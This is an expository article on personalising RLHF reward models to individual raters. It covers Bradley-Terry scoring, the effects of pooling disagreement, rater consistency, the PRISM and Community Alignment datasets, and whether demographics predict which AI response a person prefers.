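# Personalising AI preference models to individual raters

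## What must a personal preference model predict that a shared one cannot?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human judgement. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they like best. From many such choices, a developer fits a reward model, which gives any response a score meant to predict how much people will like it. The developer then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Usually the developer combines the choices of all raters (the people who score or compare the responses) without recording who chose what. This produces a pooled reward model, which gives each response a single score for everyone.

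People disagree about which responses are better. Some want a short answer where others want a thorough one, and they may want quite different things from an answer about religion or abortion. A personalised reward model takes information about the rater as input alongside the response, such as demographics, questionnaire answers, a written self-description or a record of earlier choices, so its score for the same text can differ from person to person. This information helps only if it predicts preferences that a good shared model misses, and those reflect only some of the ways people differ.

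### How choices become scores

The standard reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired contests. Every item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into a statement about scores:

P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

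The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how engineers train a preference model. They add a small output layer to a language model to turn its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single score, r. The model scores both responses in a pair, and the loss for that pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is near zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and grows as it falls behind, so training raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. When raters have marked responses on a scale instead of picking a winner, engineers commonly convert the marks into chosen and rejected pairs and discard the size of the gap.

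The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

### What pooling does to a disagreement

Suppose two raters see the same pair of responses and choose opposite ones. Let d = r(y1) − r(y2) be the difference between the rewards a shared model gives the two responses. The pooled loss is −log σ(d) − log σ(−d), which is smallest at d = 0, so the model predicts a 50% chance of each response being chosen, which describes neither rater.

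*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a population split 51% to 49% between two responses. A system that cannot tell its users apart can always give the majority response, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. Or it can give each response in proportion to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

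Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the rater's identity "hidden context" because it affects the choices but is missing from the model's input. They prove that, given unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, a pooled Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average probability that it beats another. This rule reflects how many people prefer a response, but not how much it matters to them. In their hypothetical example, a college-admissions assistant has customers who mostly come from well-off families. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less, which helps the majority a little but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

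Barreto and colleagues use a game to illustrate how much a system could gain by knowing who is asking. In the first version, a player picks one of two responses before a randomly drawn rater arrives to judge it. In the second, the player sees the rater before picking. Suppose rater A would choose response y1 90% of the time and rater B would choose it 20% of the time. The average is 55%, so a player who cannot see the rater does best by always picking y1 and is right 55% of the time. A player who can see the rater picks y1 for A and y2 for B and is right 85% of the time.

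If B's figure were 60% instead, the two raters would still differ, but the player would pick y1 for both of them, with or without knowing who the rater is, and would be right 75% of the time either way. So for picking the right response, a difference between raters matters only when it puts them on opposite sides of 50%.

### Taking a rating apart

When raters give marks on a scale, the marks contain more than a choice does. It helps to split the rating that rater u gives to response i into five parts:

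rating(u, i) = μ + a_u + b_i + c_ui + e_ui

Here μ is the overall mean. The rater main effect, a_u, is the rater's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. The response main effect, b_i, is the response's general appeal. The rater-by-response interaction, c_ui, is how much more or less this rater likes this response than those two effects would predict. The last term, e_ui, is noise, since the same person may well give a different score on another day.

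Recommender systems have long used these terms. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026), which models film ratings, starts from the first three terms alone, because some users rate conservatively and others generously. *Orthogonal Inductive Matrix Completion* (2020) adds the interaction and requires it to sum to zero for each user and each item. A large value therefore means that the user and item suit each other, regardless of how the user usually rates or how the item is usually rated.

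Now subtract two ratings by the same rater:

rating(u, 1) − rating(u, 2) = (b_1 − b_2) + (c_u1 − c_u2) + (e_u1 − e_u2)

The overall mean and the rater main effect have both dropped out. *Feature-Based Matrix Factorization* (2011) reaches the same result when it moves from a rating model to a ranking model. The term for how generously a user rates in general becomes redundant, and the paper suggests penalising it to zero.

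A small made-up example, with the noise left out, shows what the subtraction does. The overall mean is 60 in both cases.

| Case | Rater | Response 1 | Response 2 | Rater main effect | Interaction (response 1, response 2) | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order | Generous | 90 | 70 | +20 | 0, 0 | Response 1 |
| Same order | Harsh | 50 | 30 | −20 | 0, 0 | Response 1 |
| Reversed order | Generous | 90 | 70 | +20 | +10, −10 | Response 1 |
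| Reversed order | Harsh | 30 | 50 | −20 | −10, +10 | Response 2 |

In the first case, the raters' marks are 40 points apart, but both raters agree about which response is better. The response main effects are +10 and −10, and a pooled model that has learned them predicts both choices correctly. In the second case, each rater is as generous as before, but the response main effects are zero, so the raters' choices depend entirely on the interaction between rater and response. A pooled model predicts the same choice for both raters, so it will be wrong about one of them however long it trains.

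A reversal requires an interaction large enough to outweigh the difference in general appeal. Suppose the harsh rater had given 45 and 35. The interaction would then be 2.5 points in size, because this rater cares less about the difference than the generous one does, but both would still choose response 1. If one response is plainly better, for example because it is correct and the other is wrong, even quite strong personal tastes may not change the choice.

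### Predicting the level of a rating and predicting the order

In the earlier example of two raters who agree, someone who knew only the general appeal of each response would predict marks of 70 and 50, and would miss every mark by 20 points. Learning that one rater is generous and the other harsh removes the whole error, but it doesn't change the predictions of which response each rater chooses, because those were already right.

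A method can become much better at predicting ratings without becoming any better at predicting choices. Raj (2026) proves in *PEBS* that giving each rater their own offset and positive slope on a shared score can reduce rating error but does not change how the score ranks responses.

The usual measure of how well a model predicts choices is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out response pairs (pairs the model did not train on) that it orders as the rater did. Random guessing scores about 50%. Pairwise accuracy ignores confidence, so a model that gives the chosen response a 51% chance gets the same credit as one that gives it 99%. Barreto and colleagues separate predicting new choices by seen raters, whose earlier choices were in the training data, from predicting choices by unseen raters, who are new to the model. Predicting the choices of unseen raters is harder because the model needs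 another source of information about them.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built an artificial dataset that shows how much pairwise accuracy can change when reversals are common. They invented 60 raters, each of whom liked some concepts and disliked others from a list of ten, and had them all judge the same responses. On 37% of distinct response pairs, one rater preferred the first response and another preferred the second. The best single scoring rule for the whole group reached 52% accuracy on held-out pairs in one run, hardly better than chance. A rule fitted to each rater separately reached 91%. Because the researchers built in the disagreement, the 39-point gap shows what a method can recover under favourable conditions, not how much real people differ.

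### What a questionnaire answer has to do

Suppose a rater fills in a questionnaire before seeing any responses. The simplest way to use an answer is to add a fixed amount to every score predicted for raters who gave it. This does not help predict which of two responses a rater will choose, because the same amount is added to both scores and cancels when they are compared. The same is true of an amount added for age, country or any other fact about the rater. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) make the parallel point that shifting the scores by an amount that depends only on the prompt does not change the probability of any choice.

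An answer can improve the prediction of a choice only if it changes how much the features of a response count. Let f_k(y) measure feature k of a response, such as its length, and let q_u be the rater's answer. Then a model that can use the answer looks like this:

r(u, y) = Σ_k (w_k + γ_k q_u) f_k(y)

The population's weight on the feature is w_k, and the answer shifts that weight by γ_k. Comparing two responses multiplies the shift by f_k(y1) − f_k(y2), so the shift affects the comparison whenever the responses differ on the feature.

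Suppose two responses differ only in length, by one unit, and people in general put a weight of +1 on length. The model gives the longer response a 73% chance of being preferred. A rater then says that brevity is important. If this answer lowers the weight by 0.6, the chance falls to 60%, but pairwise accuracy doesn't change because the model still ranks the longer response first. If the answer lowers the weight by 1.5, the chance falls to 38% and the model ranks the shorter response first.

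Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, test whether the importance a person attaches to an attribute changes the weight they give the matching feature of a response. This is the right test, because a difference in the average marks given by people with different answers is just a rater main effect. The two responses must also differ on that feature, because a strong concern for safety doesn't help predict which of two equally harmless soup recipes a person will prefer.

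### PRISM, the dataset behind much of the evidence

Testing any of this on real people requires choices linked to names, or at least stable pseudonyms, and some independent information about each person. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, provides both. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples roughly matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. The full sample still leans White, Western and educated.

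Participants first completed a survey in which they gave their demographics, described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal assistant and rated how important attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety were to them in AI responses. Of these participants, 1,396 then had a total of 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. Each person was meant to have six conversations, but the average was 5.7. The planned six were divided equally among three types: any subject, something connected with the person's values and something controversial.

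In each conversation, the participant wrote an opening prompt and received up to four responses from different models. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 without displaying it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two of its own responses at each further turn. The two responses in these later pairs are more alike, so the larger contrasts are in the opening turn. Chen and colleagues count 29,347 usable opening-turn responses, about 3.7 per conversation, and the gap between a participant's highest and lowest rating in a conversation was typically 52 points. Because the opening ratings in a conversation all come from one person and one prompt, comparing them holds both constant, and the rater main effect drops out as in the subtraction above.

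Two features of PRISM limit what we can learn from it about current assistants. Kirk and colleagues collected the data in November and December 2023, from models ranging from GPT-4 to much weaker systems. This wide spread in quality probably makes general appeal a larger part of each choice than it would be among today's leading models. Kirk and colleagues also instructed the models to stay within 50 words, so that length would not outweigh everything else (Chen and colleagues found a median of 57 words). Raters who love or hate long, detailed answers therefore had little chance to show that preference.

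The more awkward feature of PRISM is that participants wrote their own prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, contrasts this with DICES, a dataset on conversational safety in which 70 or 120 people rate each conversation. With many raters on the same item, a researcher can average their ratings to get the item's general appeal and see directly how far each person departs from it. A response in PRISM usually has only one rater, so a researcher can detect that departure only through a model that generalises over features, for example by estimating how much a person rewards length across all of their conversations.

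That estimate mixes a person's preferences with the effects of what they ask about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon and also like jargon more than other people do. The experts' choices favour jargon, but the data contain few cases of lay readers judging the same kind of answer. The best length for a response also depends on the task, so someone who mostly asks for summaries may seem to prefer short answers when anyone making those requests would choose the same way. Comparing responses within a conversation doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from combining comparisons from different conversations into one set of weights for the person.

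It is hard to say exactly how serious the mixing is in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues found that identity partly predicted topic. For instance, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and US participants raised abortion more often than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. One cluster of prompts, all versions of "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven irreligious participants. Across such clusters, people still preferred different responses, so differences in what they asked can't explain all of the disagreement.

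## How much of the disagreement between raters is stable?

Two raters may choose different responses because their tastes differ in a lasting way. They may also disagree because of the occasion. Someone who usually enjoys detail may want two lines while cooking, and most people want something different from a summary than from a debate about abortion. Or one of them may be inconsistent and pick the other response if asked again tomorrow.

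A rater's profile can help predict only the lasting differences between raters, and nothing can predict pure inconsistency. A model can use the request to predict some of the differences that depend on the occasion, but a pooled model gets the request as input too.

We can write the weight that rater u gives to feature k in conversation c as

w_uck = w_k + s_uk + o_uck

Here w_k is the population's weight, s_uk is the rater's lasting departure from it, and o_uck is a departure specific to that conversation. Inconsistency is the noise term from the previous section. A personal profile is useful to the extent that s_uk is large compared with the other terms.

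### How often people repeat their own choices

The most direct way to measure inconsistency is to show people the same pair of responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. In the main study, 87 participants (after quality checks) compared answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, one with access to the person's stored memories and one without. Participants answered on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "About the same" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers.

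| First answer | Preferred the same response again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences held up better than slight ones, as we would expect, though with groups this small chance could easily produce the gap.

This agreement rate puts a limit on how well any model could predict the choices. Suppose that a rater has a usual answer to each pair and gives it with probability p, independently in each session. The two answers match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one:

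p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68

This gives p = 0.80. A model that somehow knew everyone's usual answers would predict 80% of their choices and miss the other 20%.

The 80% is an upper bound, because the calculation assumes that raters are equally consistent on every pair. If they instead always gave the same answer on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the other 64%, they would still agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5), but a perfect model would be right only 68% of the time. Other patterns of consistency would put the model's maximum accuracy between 68% and 80%.

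The ceiling on a model's accuracy can be higher than the retest agreement rate, because a retest compares two noisy answers while a prediction has to match only one. The researchers describe their reward model, which predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, as approaching the retest figure of 73.9%. By the same calculation, the ceiling for strong preferences could be as high as 85%, so the model may have more room to improve than that comparison suggests.

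Some of the apparent inconsistency may come from participants who stopped seeing much difference between the responses, rather than from participants who changed their minds. All 75 of the first answers favoured one response, but a participant could still answer "About the same" on the repeat. The study defines agreement as preferring the same response in both sessions, which implies that a tie on the repeat counted as a failure to agree. The paper doesn't report how many repeats were ties, but 148 of the 821 judgments in the main data were, or about 18%. If ties were equally common among the repeats, participants preferred the same response in about 83% of the repeats where they preferred either one. The upper bound for those cases would be about 91%.

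The sample is too small to settle any of this. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the 95% interval for the agreement rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and the upper bound on accuracy then lies anywhere from 68% to 87%. The comparisons come from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is wider. The pairs were also unusual, since the researchers had selected them because the memories made a substantial difference to the answer. People are probably more consistent when one response is plainly worse, as must often have happened among PRISM's 21 models. (PRISM-X, a follow-up with 530 of the PRISM participants, has a self-consistency baseline of its own.)

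### Changes in a rater's state

Raters can also change while they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, define a rater state shift as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's state during annotation, where "state" includes mood, attention and self-regulation. They focus mainly on paid raters who work under strain or read a lot of distressing material, and suspect that these raters come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation.

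They model this by letting the reward depend on the state s:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | s) = σ(r(y1 | s) − r(y2 | s))

A pooled reward model fits the average probability of each choice across all the raters' states in the data. If those states vary independently around each rater's normal judgment, they act like noise, and their effect on the average shrinks as the dataset grows. But the effect remains if many raters are pushed in the same direction. Suppose 20% of choices come from raters in a state that makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. The average probability of choosing that response then rises by 3 points, however many choices the developer collects.

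If all of a rater's choices come from one exhausting afternoon, a personalised model cannot distinguish the effects of exhaustion from the rater's taste, and it will treat both as lasting. Choices from several days would help to separate them.

This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence of it among preference raters, and most of the documented strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling. They propose looking for drift within a session and for changes that appear in many raters at once, for example after a company rewrites its instructions. Choices that stayed stable over time, after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes in the instructions, would count against the hypothesis. Such an audit needs timestamps and ideally rater identities. Direct records of what raters had seen beforehand are usually unavailable.

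### Lasting differences in PRISM

Chen and colleagues used PRISM to estimate how much its 1,396 participants differed in the weights they gave to 12 measurable features of a response, such as its length and whether it contained refusal phrases. They fitted a mixed model, a regression that estimates how far each participant's weights typically depart from the average and how far the weights in each conversation typically depart from that participant's own. They compared only responses within the same conversation. They also divided ratings by each participant's usual spread, so that people who used the whole slider would not appear to have stronger tastes.

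Five of the 12 features tested showed significant differences between participants after correction for multiple testing. The first five rows below list these features, and the last row is included for contrast. Each figure is a standard deviation (SD) of the weights.

| Feature | Between participants | Between conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| Refusal or disclaimer language | 0.121 | 0.131 |
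| Coherence | 0.100 | 0.162 |
| Density of names and numbers | 0.085 | 0.124 |
| Lists and headings | 0.076 | 0.001 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.002 | 0.156 |

The between-person SD of 0.17 is substantial compared with the average weight on length, which was 0.23. If the weights follow a bell curve, about two thirds of participants have a lasting weight between 0.06 and 0.40. About 9% have a weight below zero, so they prefer the shorter response when everything else is equal. People therefore differ mostly in how much they like length, not in whether they like it. This can still affect their choices. When the shorter response is better in some other way, a person with a weak preference for length may pick it while a person with a strong one picks the longer response.

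For ten of the 12 features, the weights varied at least as much between conversations as between people. Relevance was the extreme case, as its weight changed a good deal from one conversation to another but hardly differed between people, so a personal profile could capture almost nothing about it. Some of the variation between conversations followed patterns that participants shared. Length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and relevance counted for less on controversial topics. A pooled model that takes the prompt as input can learn these patterns without any information about the rater.

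To check that their model had not mistaken these shared patterns for personal taste, Chen and colleagues let the weights vary with prompt length and conversation type. The between-person SD for length fell only from 0.171 to 0.165, and four features still showed significant differences. This partly addresses the mixing of tastes and topics described in the previous section, though people's prompts differ in many ways besides length and broad type. Participants also worked in short sessions, so a mood that carried over from one conversation to the next would count as a stable difference.

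Chen and colleagues tested whether the differences between participants could be due to chance. For each of four features, they simulated 100 datasets in which participants did not differ. The statistic that measures the evidence for differences never rose above 5.7 in these simulations, but in the real data it was at least 15 for all four features, and 103 for length. When they also let some simulated participants be noisier than others, the highest value for length was 7.8.

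A second method, a moment estimator, gave much weaker support. It assumes less about how the weights are distributed and is based on how closely a participant's weights in one half of their conversations track those in the other half. For length, it estimated the lasting variance at 5.9 squared rating points, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9. (A true variance can't be negative, but an imprecise estimate can.) The mixed model's estimate on the same scale, about 19.3, is just inside that interval. The moment estimator's interval excluded zero for only two of the 12 features.

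The choice between these estimates affects how many people we would expect to prefer shorter responses. If the variance for length were 5.9, the standard deviation would be 2.4 rating points around an average weight of 5.6, and only about 1% of people would prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. The evidence for lasting differences between raters in PRISM depends on the mixed model, and the size of those differences is quite uncertain.

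### Why individual estimates did not reproduce

If participants have lasting weights, the weights estimated from one half of a person's conversations should resemble those estimated from the other half. Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations at random 50 times and found that the two sets of estimates hardly agreed. The average correlation was 0.021, and no feature's correlation was above 0.05.

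The two analyses are consistent because they answer different questions. Suppose we toss 1,400 coins six times each. If more of them come up heads almost every time than chance would predict, we can be confident that some are biased. But we still can't tell which ones, because many fair coins will also have come up heads almost every time.

Half of a typical PRISM history is about three conversations and ten or eleven responses. Those responses differ from one another in many ways at once, and the ratings are noisy. The correlation we should expect between the two halves is roughly

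lasting variance / (lasting variance + error variance)

so it will be close to zero whenever the error is much larger than the differences between people.

Chen and colleagues tested this with recovery simulations. They generated artificial ratings for the actual PRISM design, with lasting differences of a known size between participants, and ran the same split-half procedure on them. When the simulated participants had no lasting differences, the correlations stayed within 0.004 of zero. With differences of the size the mixed model had estimated, the correlations ranged from 0.006 to 0.044 and averaged 0.020 over the 12 features, almost exactly the average in the real data. Doubling the SD of the differences between participants raised the correlations to at most 0.133.

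The failure to reproduce is therefore expected even if the differences are real. It is not strong evidence for them either, because the expected correlations with and without lasting differences are so close. For length, the observed correlation of 0.018 falls between the 0.001 expected with no lasting differences and the 0.044 expected with differences of the estimated size.

The 0.044 implies that the error variance in a half-history is about 22 times the lasting variance. If doubling the data halves this error variance, each rater would need roughly 60 conversations like PRISM's before half of the variation in the estimated weights on length reflected real differences between people. Length is the easiest of the 12 features to estimate. Raters had a median of six conversations, so it is not surprising that personal weights did little to improve Chen and colleagues' predictions of held-out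 choices.

The reasons participants gave for their choices were much more reproducible across the same splits, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, so participants were not answering carelessly. Part of this consistency came from some people giving higher marks in general. For the relative importance of different reasons, the correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.54.

### How similar responses hide disagreement

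As the previous section explained, a person's taste for a feature affects their choice only if the responses differ on that feature, so even a strong, lasting taste may not show when the responses are similar.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, nobody's choices will show which group they belong to.

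Researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three of the responses were hand-picked to differ in values, for example traditional versus secular-rational values, or security ("survival") versus personal autonomy ("self-expression"). People's choices varied widely on both dimensions within every country. The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 language models. In English, almost all of the models' answers expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, a range that covered only 41% of the human scores.

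Some of the spread in people's scores is chance rather than stable taste. Each person's score on a dimension averages at most about seven prompts, if the prompts were evenly divided, so even people who chose at random would have had noticeably different scores. The narrow range of the models' answers is harder to dismiss, because the researchers repeated the sampling 20 times for each model.

Researchers usually produce candidate responses by running a model several times on the same prompt. Each run is independent, so each tends to give the model's default kind of answer. Making the choice of words more random did not reliably produce more variety in values. Zhang and colleagues instead use what they call negatively correlated sampling. They ask one model to write four responses in a single output and tell it that the responses should represent diverse values. Because the model writes each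 response with the earlier ones in view, it is less likely to repeat a kind of answer it has already given. The share of four-response sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% with independent runs to 60% with this method, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%.

They also tested whether this variety makes preferences easier to learn. They replaced the human choices on PRISM prompts with those of an AI judge that always picked the response closer to one given value, then fine-tuned a model on the judge's choices. When the candidates were PRISM's original responses from 21 models, fine-tuning barely moved the model toward that value, and the fine-tuned model beat the original only about half the time. When the candidates were contrasting responses from a single model, it won about 70% to 90% of the time. Because the judge's preference was fixed,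 the experiment tests the responses and not how much people differ. But if fine-tuning learned so little from even a consistent judge on PRISM's responses, it could easily have missed real differences in people's values there too.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters from the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the opening turn, raters chose among three contrasting responses and one default response. The median rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see directly which responses divide people. Some of the disagreement on any one prompt still comes from raters' inconsistency, so isolating the stable part requires following the same raters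 across many prompts.

Pairs of contrasting responses also make people disagree more often than they would over an assistant's ordinary answers, so a personal model that does well on such pairs may add much less when the real candidates are all alike.

### Photographs, jokes and odours

Other kinds of judgment give some idea of how much personal taste a model can recover when people provide more data. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, reanalysed public datasets in which people judged faces, artworks, photographs, jokes and smells. For each rater left out of training, a model used a few of their judgments to infer how much weight they gave to dimensions that all raters shared, and predicted the rest of their judgments. Higashi measured how much better these predictions were than those of a model with no individual differences. For ratings, the measure was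 the correlation between a person's predicted and actual ratings, which is unaffected by how generous that person is overall.

The gains from modelling raters individually were mostly small. In two photograph datasets, the correlation rose by 0.029 and 0.017 when the model had 100 ratings from each person, and with 20 ratings there was no significant gain in either. Jokes had the weakest consensus of any dataset, and the individual model predicted them better. But allowing a person's preference to be the reverse of the shared one, rather than just stronger or weaker, added at most 0.007. Low agreement therefore doesn't mean that many people want the opposite of what the majority wants. Higashi detected no gain for odours, but that dataset had only 55 raters and rather uninformative descriptions of the molecules, so it can't show that people's tastes in smells are alike.

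Artworks gave the largest gain, 0.123 with 100 ratings per person. The main dimension ran from abstract to figurative, and 28% of raters leaned the opposite way from the population on it. When 129 university students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, the gain was only 0.028. The amount of personal taste depends on who is rating as well as what they rate, so PRISM's figures may not hold for the users of a particular product.

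Stable tastes were much easier to recover from dense data. In one study, participants repeatedly arranged the same 20 faces by how similar their personalities seemed, over about 50 trials. Higashi's model summarised each person in four numbers, and summaries from separate sets of trials agreed well (intraclass correlation 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement). This figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.021 from PRISM, because the model's summary of each person relies heavily on data from other people. But the result does suggest that repeated judgments of the same few items can reveal a person's stable tastes far better than a handful of conversations on different subjects.

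A taste that is stable in one domain may not carry over to another. The 129 students also rated fashion and landscape photographs, and those who disagreed with the majority about art were no more likely to disagree with it about fashion or landscapes.

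## Do demographic details predict which response a person prefers?

According to the estimate in the last section, each PRISM participant would have needed roughly 60 conversations before their choices showed reasonably well how much they like long responses. A developer can collect a new user's age, gender and education with a one-minute form before the user has chosen between any responses. One method in *PRISM-X* (2026) gives the model such details, for example that a user is male, retired, aged 55 to 64 and a native English speaker. These details help only to the extent that people who share them also have similar tastes.

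### From characteristics to rater weights

Let w_u be the list of rater u's lasting weights on the features of a response, such as its length or its use of headings. Let z_u be a list of the rater's characteristics written as numbers, for example 1 for people over 55 and 0 for everyone else, plus one entry that equals 1 for everybody. Then

w_u = B z_u + e_u

B is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each characteristic. Each entry is how much a characteristic shifts the weight on a feature, and the column for the constant holds the baseline weights. The remainder, e_u, is the difference between this rater's weights and those we would expect from their characteristics. Any other fact about a rater, such as a personality score or a questionnaire answer, enters the equation in the same way.

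The difference between the scores of two responses is then

r(u, y1) − r(u, y2) = (B z_u) · (f(y1) − f(y2)) + e_u · (f(y1) − f(y2))

where the dot means multiplying feature by feature and adding up. A developer who has only the form knows nothing about e_u, and the best guess for it is zero. Personalisation from a form alone therefore uses only B z_u, and it ranks the responses identically for everyone who filled in the form the same way. To learn anything about e_u, the developer needs some of the rater's own choices, or other information about them.

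The form is more useful when more of the variation in w_u comes from B z_u. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight on length averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.171 between participants. If demographics explained 5% of that variance, the weights predicted from the form would have a standard deviation of only 0.171 × √0.05 = 0.038, so about two thirds of them would lie between 0.19 and 0.27. The form would identify practically none of the roughly 9% of people who prefer shorter responses.

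### Why a significant group difference may predict little

Suppose that 70% of one group and 60% of another prefer the longer of two responses. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 studies. But most people in both groups prefer the longer response, so a model should predict that everyone will prefer it. If the groups are the same size, the model is right 65% of the time whether or not it knows each person's group.

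If 55% of one group and 45% of another equally large group prefer response A to response B, the best prediction depends on the group. Using group membership raises a model's accuracy only from 50% to 55%.

| Share preferring the longer response in each group | Accuracy without the group | Accuracy with the group |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 65% | 65% |
| 55% and 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 70% and 30% | 50% | 70% |

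In the first row, knowing the group slightly improves the predicted probabilities, reducing the average loss per choice from 0.647 to 0.642. The improvement is real but too small to matter much.

Combining several characteristics improves predictions slowly, because their effects often partly cancel. Suppose three unrelated characteristics each move a person's chance of preferring the longer response up or down by 5 percentage points from 50%. For a quarter of people, all three shifts point the same way, and the model is right 65% of the time. For everyone else, two of the shifts cancel and the model is right 55% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 57.5%.

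### Models that learned raters instead of groups

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn a link between demographics and judgments if it gets plenty of examples. They combined five datasets in which people in the United States had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, for a total of 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts by 2,614 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, with the kind of output layer that reward models use, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text.

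They compared versions of the model that received different information:

- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and a number identifying the rater
- the text, the demographics and the number

They then tested each version on new texts rated by people in the training data, and separately on raters who were not in it. They scored each version by macro-average F1, which gives rare rating categories as much weight as common ones.

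For seen raters, demographics gave a small but consistent gain over the text alone on all five tasks. The identifying number gave a much larger one, and adding demographics to the number made no substantial difference. For unseen raters, demographics added almost nothing on any task. (The number couldn't help there either, since the model had no earlier ratings to connect it with.)

Demographics helped the model predict the responses of people it had seen but not of new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the model was using rare combinations of characteristics to recognise individuals. In the offensiveness data, 17 raters were White women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one was a White non-binary person aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. The demographic description identifies that person as precisely as an ID number would. When the researchers separated raters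 with unique profiles from those with common ones, they found the largest gains in the first group and no consistent or substantial gain in the second. They also mention the possibility that people with rare profiles have had experiences that affect their judgments more, but this would not explain why ID numbers provided all the benefit of demographics and more.

Asking a model to imagine the rater, without training it to do so, worked no better. Adding a demographic description to the prompt of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B made little difference or slightly hurt its predictions on most tasks. Only the politeness predictions improved, by about 3 points. The description helped a 70B version of the model on three tasks and hurt it on two.

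These raters judged texts rather than choosing between AI responses. A model given a rater's identifying number can learn that the rater calls almost everything offensive, but this general severity (a rater main effect) wouldn't help predict which of two texts the same person would call worse. The large gain from the identifying number therefore probably overstates how much individual data would improve predictions of choices. It is harder to attribute the failure of demographics to this difference in task, because they could have helped by predicting either a rater's general severity or their reaction to particular texts.

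The model tested on unseen raters was trained on limited data. It had only 86 training raters for safety and about 180 each for intimacy and offensiveness, which is few for learning how four characteristics interact with the content of a text. Sentiment had 1,036 training raters, but the ten most common profiles in that dataset all belonged to people aged 50 to 79. The profiles also left out politics and religion. Orlikowski and colleagues cite conflicting work by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein from 2023, in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings and rater identifiers made them worse.

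The offensiveness data also show that groups can differ significantly even when demographics are poor predictors. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), which introduced the dataset, regresses the ratings on demographics, controlling for the comment being rated. On the five-point scale, Black raters scored comments about 0.29 points higher than White raters did, and Hispanic raters about 0.30 points lower. Several age groups also differed significantly from the youngest. But these are differences in how severely the groups rate in general, so they would not help predict which of two comments a rater finds more offensive.

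### Group differences in choices between AI responses

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) addresses this question more directly because it analyses choices between AI replies. A little over 200 people made more than 1,300 comparisons between nine AI models' replies to 100 interpersonal dilemmas, such as a relative asking for money when you are short of it yourself. Participants also gave their demographics and filled in the Basic Empathy Scale, which measures how well people understand others' feelings (cognitive empathy) and how much they share them (affective empathy). Wang and colleagues split participants at the median on each measure and ranked the nine models within each group.

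The rankings differed a good deal between groups of participants. Llama 3 70B came fifth overall but first or second in the high-empathy groups, while Qwen1.5 110B came first or second in the low-empathy groups. Qwen1.5 110B's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American participants.

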